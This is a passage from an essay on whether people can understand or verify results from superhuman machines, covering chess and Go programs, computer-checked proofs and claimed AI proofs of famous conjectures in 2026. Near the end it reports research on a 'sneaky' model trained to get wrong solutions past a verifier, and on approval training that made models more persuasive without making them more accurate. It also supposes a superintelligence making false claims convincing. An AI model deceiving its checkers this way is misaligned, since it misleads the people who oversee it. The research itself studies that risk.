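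The dispute continued in 2026. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki's version has a gap because it doesn't adequately show how to produce the many distinct structures it relies on. He says his own theory fills the gap, but mathematicians haven't generally accepted his claimed proof either. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, again attributed the objections to misunderstandings. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, April 2026) reports first steps towards writing the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It contains only skeletal code for the argument leading to Corollary 3.12, so it doesn't settle whether the disputed step is valid.

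If Mochizuki's proof is correct, most experts have failed to follow it for 14 years. That would show that a research community can go many years without understanding one person's work, but not that some ideas are impossible for humans to understand, since Mochizuki and the colleagues who say they understand the proof are human.

However, experts would also be stuck if the proof was wrong, because nobody can follow an argument past a step that doesn't hold. Suppose half of all claimed proofs of famous conjectures by respected mathematicians are right, and that after ten years experts remain unconvinced by 5% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A proof that still hasn't convinced them would then have only about a 5% chance of being right. These figures are invented, but mathematicians have a good record with difficult proofs that turned out to be correct. Grigori Perelman posted his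 very condensed proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and several teams had written out the details by 2006.

The same reasoning would be much weaker for a proof by a superintelligence. If 99% of its claimed proofs were correct but experts couldn't follow half of the correct ones, a proof that left them unconvinced would still have about a 98% chance of being correct. People's failure to follow an argument suggests an error only if they can usually follow correct arguments from the same source.

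### A slope or a wall

When a group works something out, the next generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower field, and people with narrow fields have to work in teams. Jones found signs of all of this among American inventors. Each decade, their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years, their teams grew by about 17%, and they became less likely to switch fields. He also found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their best-known work about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

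If the age at which researchers start contributing keeps rising by 0.6 years per decade, a starting age of 30 today would become 60 in five hundred years. Teachers may slow this trend by finding shorter routes, as Arnold did with Abel's theorem. An idea would be permanently out of reach only if learning it took more than a lifetime and nobody could shorten the learning or divide it among several people.

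The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb reported in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy (roughly the growth each researcher produces) halves about every 13 years. This measure would also fall if more researchers worked on things that don't raise economic growth, so it is only a rough guide to how hard ideas are to find.

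Whether falling research productivity only slows progress or also limits how far it can go depends on why productivity falls. If the number of researchers stays the same and each one's output keeps halving every 13 years, all future progress will add up to about 19 years of progress at today's rate, even with unlimited time.

But the decline may depend on how much people have already discovered rather than on the date. Science would then be like the swamp that Boudry and Vlerick described, where each discovery is harder than the last but none is impossible. The figures from Bloom and his colleagues fit both patterns, because the number of researchers kept growing throughout the period studied. Even if no discovery is impossible, people could keep falling behind a machine whose progress slowed less.

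### What the record leaves out

The history of science and mathematics is a biased sample, because people can only record the ideas they have had. Libraries would contain only ideas that humans had worked out whether humans could work out 99% of the ideas that any mind can have or 1%. A long list of successes therefore doesn't show what share of all ideas humans can work out.

Choosing the problems in advance removes part of this bias, since the failures then count as well. Ought did this on a small scale with the 40 problems in its relays. On a larger scale, the mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of 23 problems in 1900 to guide the coming century. Mathematicians have since settled most of those stated precisely enough to have an answer, sometimes by proving that what Hilbert asked for doesn't exist. The Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, is still open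 after more than 160 years. This is a strong record for about a century of work, but Hilbert could include only questions that someone in 1900 was able to ask.

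## What people have learned from machines that outplay them

Chess and Go programs that outplay every human find good moves that no human would have chosen, so researchers can test whether people can follow ideas they didn't come up with. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who is winning in a given position and which moves are promising. A search then tries possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions.

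AlphaZero trained without human games, but human players already knew much of what it learned. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the numbers its network computes. People can use this overlap as a starting point for learning the rest of what AlphaZero knows.

### Finding concepts that humans lack

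Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and humans lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, with 16,384 entries in the layers they searched. They represented a concept as another list of the same length, mostly zeros. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

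To find v without deciding in advance what to look for, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it had considered and rejected. At each step t they required

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t),

where z⁺(t) is the network's list for the preferred continuation and z⁻(t) is its list for a rejected one. They then looked for the simplest v that met all these conditions. If a layer had only three numbers, and the preferred position gave (4, 7, 1) and the rejected one (4, 2, 3), then v = (0, 1, 0) would score them 7 and 2. The concept would be whatever the second number keeps track of. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

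They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. One version was rated 75 points above the other, which is a large difference at that level of play. This made them more likely to find concepts the program had learned late in its training.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. It improved much more than a pupil trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A small set of examples brought it to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play, so the machine, too, learned a concept far faster from examples than by discovering it. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

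To check that the concepts were new, Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This test removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

### Lessons for four grandmasters

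*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, named the four players who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

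| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of puzzles the players solved rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle a grandmaster, playing White, moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king less well protected. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen, worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. After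 seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained how the pawn's advance helped White. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept but solved two of the four new ones.

The design is a good one because many philosophers would check for understanding by testing people on new cases. If the players' chance of solving a puzzle had stayed the same, they would have gained this much by luck only about 2% of the time. But no comparison group studied something else, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raised the second possibility, although they thought it less likely with players who constantly look for hidden ideas. They described the result as a proof of concept.

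One person who clearly learned one of a machine's concepts would refute the claim that no human can, so having only four players matters less for that than for estimating how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The study couldn't have produced that estimate even with a thousand grandmasters, because it tested people only on concepts that another program had already learned from examples.

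The earlier version of the study also describes failures. In the first round of puzzles on a concept that puts space ahead of material, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but missed part of the plan behind it. In the final round, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move on a new puzzle because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspected that they were falling back on familiar strategies. The players had limited time for the lessons, so these failures don't show that they couldn't have learned the concepts with more time.

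### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from stronger programs. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose its famous move 37 in the second game once in 10,000 times, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A later version beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

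In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another program that plays better than any human, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

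They measured novelty by finding the move where each game first departed from every earlier game in the data. This move tends to come later over the years because the stock of old games keeps growing, but after the programs appeared, players began to depart earlier. Their new moves also got better. Before 2016, a new move scored 0.61 points lower than a familiar one on the researchers' quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was 0.09.

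*Computers and chess masters* describes two studies of Go players. Choi and colleagues found that move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the release of a free Go program in early 2017. In less than two years it levelled off at about two percentage points above the old level, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues found that players in the Korean army who had no access to such a program didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This suggests that people improved by studying with the programs, though military service may also have left less time for practice.

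### Copying a move and knowing why it works

A player who memorises a program's moves could improve without understanding them, like the man in the Chinese room who follows his rulebook. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the professionals' improvement. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had also improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although 99% of games have departed from all earlier games by move 21, so players can hardly have memorised an answer for each position. Players also responded better right after an opponent had made a move that the program wouldn't have chosen.

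These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but players could still have copied general habits. Someone who noticed that programs often invade the corners early could do the same in positions nobody had seen before, without knowing why it works. Researchers would have to find positions where the habit is a mistake and test whether players recognise the exception. Another program might also have recommended the moves that differ from KataGo's first choice.

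Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found less change in 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. He sorted the openings mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018 but was soon changing no faster than before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. Young professionals in Japan, working without machines, had changed the openings much more in the early 1930s.

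The two findings are compatible, because Shin and colleagues counted new sequences anywhere in the first 60 moves, and players can find many of these within old families of openings. Beheim's result also suggests that Ke Jie was too hard on his predecessors. Researchers who replayed three centuries of games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero found that human moves had been slowly getting closer to its choices long before it existed, and that agreement rose steeply once such a program became public in 2017.

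Human Go players didn't catch up with the machines. According to Beheim, no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With that gap, the human would expect to score less than one point in a thousand games. People learned some of what the machines had found but still had almost no chance of beating them, as we would expect if the outrunning claim is true.

Some of the gap is due to calculation, which can't be taught. AlphaZero can examine far more continuations than a grandmaster in the time available. But calculation can also reveal a plan that people can learn once they see it, as the grandmasters did with the bishop. Nobody has measured how much of the programs' advantage comes from such plans and how much from calculation alone. So when professionals stopped improving, they may have been near a limit on what they could grasp, or they may have learned most of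 what a person can use at the board.

### Concepts that might stay alien

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the term "explanatory optimism" for the hope that people could learn everything important that a machine knows. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal causes.

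They picture two overlapping circles, one for the machine's concepts and one for human concepts. The overlap contains shared concepts, such as the human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. The rest of the machine's circle contains concepts that humans don't have yet. People might acquire some of these through effort, translation or a good explanation, which would expand the human circle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if people could never understand it at all. If M is the machine's set of concepts and H is the human set, the alien concepts A are a subset of M \ H, the part of M outside H.

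The strong principle of explanatory optimism is that humans can understand everything important to an intelligence's behaviour if its knowledge belongs to a certain class of complexity. The weak principle is that they can understand most of what is important. Both allow humans enough time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. This is close to the given-time claim, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to Deutsch's view that some minds can explain anything.

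They explicitly offer no argument that either principle is true. They argue that their field depends on at least the weak one, because researchers couldn't explain networks whose concepts they mostly couldn't understand. That gives researchers a reason to hope the weak principle is true, but it isn't evidence for it. They also don't define the class of complexity, so a defender of the strong principle could answer any counterexample by saying that the machine falls outside the class.

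The word "most" has a similar problem. If researchers could explain 95% of a chess program's moves, they would still be unable to explain about two moves in a 40-move game, and those two might be the ones that won it. The weak principle could therefore be true of a machine even if people failed to understand the part of its thinking that made it better than them.

An alien concept that mattered to a machine's behaviour would refute the strong principle, but a concept that nobody has learned yet may just need better teaching. Schut and colleagues' method could help to distinguish the two. If another network quickly learned a concept from examples, and human experts still couldn't use it after years of every kind of teaching, it would be a strong candidate for an alien concept. Their study was far too short to identify one, since each player had only four new puzzles per concept.

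### Why a game is an easy case

AlphaZero's moves might be understandable only because chess is limited. However strange a move looks, it obeys rules that people know and is meant to lead to a checkmate they would recognise. A machine working on medicine or physics might produce ideas that people couldn't interpret through familiar rules or a recognisable goal.

Even a game with limited rules can have moves that people don't understand. Computers have worked out the best play in every chess position with up to seven pieces, and in some of them the quickest forced win takes more than 500 moves. People can look up whether any single move is correct, but nobody has found a plan behind long stretches of these wins. Even a superintelligence may have no explanation of the moves that is shorter than the search that found them. AlphaZero's bishop move, by contrast, had a reason that a grandmaster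 could state in a sentence. Whether people can follow a machine therefore depends partly on how often its best ideas have short reasons, and we can't judge from success in chess how often they would in other fields.

Chess also made the teaching easier. The new concepts mostly combined ideas every grandmaster already knows, such as weak pawns, space and king safety. This allowed Schut and colleagues to teach with examples alone, and they accept that other fields might need new language. A pupil who had never heard of a molecule would learn much less from solved chemistry problems. If a machine's ideas depended on many concepts as new to people as molecules are to that pupil, people would have to learn those first, and the chess study didn't test whether they could.

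Go players can also try a move against a program and see within seconds how it changes their chances of winning. A doctor who learned a new principle from a machine might wait years to find out whether she was applying it correctly. Sotala's review found that people often fail to become skilled at jobs where feedback is slow or unclear. Mathematics is closer to games in this respect, at least where a computer can check the proof.

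The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and Schut and colleagues chose them partly because AlphaZero's concepts might be just beyond what they could find alone. Concepts much further beyond a student's understanding would be harder to teach in one lesson. Teachers might teach them in stages, perhaps starting with easier lessons from earlier versions of the program, but this would work only if students who had mastered one stage could learn the next.

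A machine acting in the world would have many more options than a chess player. It could win a game of online chess by crashing its opponent's computer. A grandmaster who had studied only its moves on the board wouldn't predict this, though she would easily understand it afterwards.

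## Checking a result without understanding it

People who can't learn an idea from a machine may still be able to check that it is right. Suppose ten parcels weigh 14, 22, 36, 38, 46, 52, 64, 70, 88 and 94 kilograms, and a shipping clerk wants a set that weighs exactly 200 kilograms in total. There are 1,024 ways to choose from ten parcels, so finding a set could take her hundreds of tries. But if a machine outputs 14, 22, 70 and 94, she can confirm the answer with three additions. Fifty parcels would allow more than a quadrillion choices, and she could still check an answer in a few minutes.

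She has no such short check if the machine claims that no set of parcels weighs exactly 201 kilograms. She could try all 1,024 choices, or she might notice that every parcel weighs an even number of kilograms. Even numbers never add up to an odd one, which rules out every choice at once and explains why the claim is true. With less regular weights, a list of failed choices might be the only proof anyone had. Checking a result is much easier than finding it only when somebody can supply a short check, or a long one that a machine can carry out.

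### Proofs too long to survey

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem depends on a long list of this kind. The theorem says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Appel and Haken considered the smallest map that would need a fifth colour and showed that it would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand particular arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that any map containing it can be coloured with four colours if every smaller map can. This means that a smallest map needing a fifth colour can't exist, so no map needs one. The computer ran for about 1,200 hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

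The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. He thought a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look over the whole argument and confirm each step. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part. People believed it because they trusted the machine and its program, much as physicists trust an instrument, so accepting the theorem meant letting experimental evidence into mathematics.

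Tymoczko compared this to a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius called Simon. Simon begins with ordinary proofs, but later announces that some are too long to print and that he has verified them himself. Other Martians can't always reconstruct these proofs, but they accept the results anyway, under the heading "Simon says". A superintelligence that people believed because it had usually been right would be in Simon's position.

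Other philosophers thought Tymoczko had exaggerated the change. Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to recognise it, but that being surveyable is not part of what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on experience, since anyone who accepts another person's long calculation assumes that person was careful. The classification of finite simple groups, which hardly anyone has ever known in full, requires the same sort of trust.

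These are good reasons to say that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem is true, but they leave open whether anyone knows why it is true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected a continuing desire to understand the proof. He thought that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do that.

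As a young man, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His results came faster than other mathematicians' understanding of them, and within a few years people were leaving the field, although plenty of work remained. He thought this was partly because his papers were hard to learn from unless the reader already shared his background. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent more effort on teaching people how he thought.

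### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could say whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

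The two halves of this answer need very different checks. For the first half, the three researchers produced a colouring with fewer than 10,000 triples to inspect, which a person could do within a working week at ten seconds each. For the second half, they had to rule out every colouring of 7,825 numbers, and the number of colourings has more than 2,300 digits. A program used symmetry and logic to discard most colourings in bulk and split the rest into about a million cases, which 800 processors finished in two days. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

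A person reading 30 bytes (roughly 30 characters) a second without stopping would need about 210,000 years to read the proof. A million readers could divide it up and finish in about 11 weeks. They would find steps like this one: if 3 and 4 are red, then 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, then 13 must be red. Each chain of steps ends when some number would have to be both colours. The readers would have confirmed that every chain ends this way, but none of them would know why the limit is 7,825, even after comparing notes. As with the longest chess endings, there may be no shorter explanation for any mind to find.

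Nobody organised the million readers. A separate program checked the proof, as the clerk might let a calculator check her additions.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and rejects it unless every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from earlier steps. Most mathematicians who use one now use Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking, and that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. With a checker like this, the Martians would not have to trust Simon. A successful check would be just as reliable even if his proof were too long for any of them to read.

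Mathematicians turned to proof checkers partly because people's own proofs had become too complicated. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. Referees spent years on it and could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, finished a proof so complex that he wasn't certain it was right, and asked whether anyone could put it into the proof checker Lean (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Johan Commelin led a team that verified and simplified the proof. According to Lean (2026), they did this without fully understanding it. Scholze said Lean had helped them find their way through the "thick jungle" of his argument, so a checker can also help people understand a proof.

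Translating a proof into Lean used to take people months or years. In August 2026 a team of AI agents running Anthropic's Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant to do the same job. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled the 13 million lines himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

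Buzzard later listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof by an AI (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Does the theorem written in Lean mean the same as the informal statement? Does Lean accept the code without errors? Is that theorem really what the code establishes? And does the proof depend on a flaw in the kernel? Software can answer the second question and do most of the checking for the last two. A superintelligence might be very good at finding kernel bugs, which is a reason to run several independent checkers. People have to answer the first question, because only they know what they meant by the informal statement.

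Small details in formal definitions can mislead a reader about what has been proved. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so by convention subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0, which is false for ordinary subtraction. A similar slip in the definitions could turn a famous conjecture into something false or trivial.

Even Lean code that compiles may prove less than its readers think. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalize the disproof in Lean. In one, the system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that compiled but proved nothing. In the other, the researchers assumed the two deepest results the argument needed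 instead of proving them. In late June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a newer model to produce a version with no extra assumptions.

People can check a short statement in familiar terms even if its proof runs to millions of lines. They would have more trouble with a theorem about objects that a superintelligence had invented. If the theorem's definitions used concepts that no human could learn, people could confirm the proof without knowing what it proved.

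### A written proof and its translation

The difference between checking a proof and understanding it became a practical problem in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI claimed that it can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents reached the solution in 88 hours and spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean.

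OpenAI's solution relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid, which the official problem allows. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried".

OpenAI published a written proof along with the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. They illustrated the danger of such a mismatch with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The code compiled, but that was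 not evidence that the written proof was correct.

The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof are subtler. At one point the written version bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Still, mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true are studying an argument that Lean hasn't fully checked.

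On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming that a flow can break down with no outside force. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release, so nobody else could fully check the paper at the time.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, which the company selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science.

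The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The rest depended on human readers or on later formalisation. The mathematicians who had advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the findings. In mid-November Buzzard noted that the strictest Lean tests had not yet been run on many of the findings.

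If a specialist needed three months of full-time work to understand one family of results, it would take 372 specialists three months to get through the whole release. If such releases kept arriving, mathematicians could use proof checkers to keep up with which theorems are true, but they would fall behind in understanding why.

### What the Yang–Mills proof proves

Later in October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the proof would show that its equations make sense without approximations. This is the first half of another Clay Institute problem. A committee of five outside physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had a 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand", according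 to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University website, objects that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official problem explicitly excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. Neither side disputes that the code compiles, but they disagree about whether it proves the theorem people wanted. Running more checkers won't settle that disagreement.

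The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem stayed unsolved because too few people had the right skill and interest, not because it was beyond human ability.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems on Hilbert's 1900 list, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof.

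Other mathematicians repeated the checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran two independent checkers, which took about 3 and 28 minutes. A person reading one line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 12 years to read the files.

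Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. The same reader could finish it in less than three weeks, though she would understand little at that speed. The first version of a machine's proof can be hundreds of times longer than it needs to be, so its length is poor evidence that people can't understand the idea. Alpöge expected most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

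Nobody could yet explain the proof in full. Alpöge chose the general approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that his summary of Claude's part might make no sense. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen claims, none of which it proves outright.

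On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford also posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, also of Stanford, had been reading it for months. Within hours, people using AI models reported problems in the draft, which Masullo had already said was not ready to circulate. The episode shows that even an expert may be slow to check a long human proof that has no formal version.

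### What mathematicians want from these proofs

James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, but almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis (RH). *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes him as saying, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, writing "Now the work on RH can begin" and comparing him to someone who takes the right volume off a shelf in a library of every possible book.

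The Erdős result gives some support to Calegari's hope that mathematicians can learn from a machine's proof. On the day OpenAI announced the proof, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified it and restated it in terms others in the field could use. Park points out that they first had to discuss, simplify and improve the machine's argument. He describes a proof as a product, and understanding as a capacity that a country loses if it stops training mathematicians. He also wants AIs to supply machine-checkable versions of the claims behind important decisions, though he accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises or address the wrong question.

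The economist Filipe Campante is more optimistic about the experts' future. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, he argues that people who can work out what an AI has done will be in greater demand as its proofs get harder to follow. He cites an experiment with readers of a German newspaper. Those who had to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones trusted the newspaper less afterwards but visited it more. The comparison works only as long as experts can explain the proofs, because nobody would have a reason to pay them for explanations if they fell as far behind as everyone else.

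### Arguments in ordinary language

Most important claims aren't theorems, so people have to judge them by reading arguments. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model got more answers right, but its solutions became harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model.

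Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model to be legible as well. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model sometimes played a helpful role, earning rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and sometimes a sneaky role, earning rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. But with this training, the helpful model solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness.

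In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had trained mainly for correct answers wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages. When the company also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training models on human approval made them better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to decide, but no better at the tasks themselves, and people accepted wrong answers more often.

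The people in Kirchner's experiment could have solved the problems themselves, so it shows what happens when checkers lack time, not ability. But its sneaky solutions suggest a danger for checkers who lack the ability. A superintelligence could explain a false claim so well that people felt they had understood it, and they would have no proof checker to correct them. Some arguments are also too large for any judge to check piece by piece.

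People can sometimes check a machine's claim by acting on it. If a machine recommends a new alloy for a bridge, engineers can make a sample and load it until it breaks, without knowing why it is strong. Checking a prediction that a drug will still be safe after thirty years of use is slower, because the most direct test takes thirty years.
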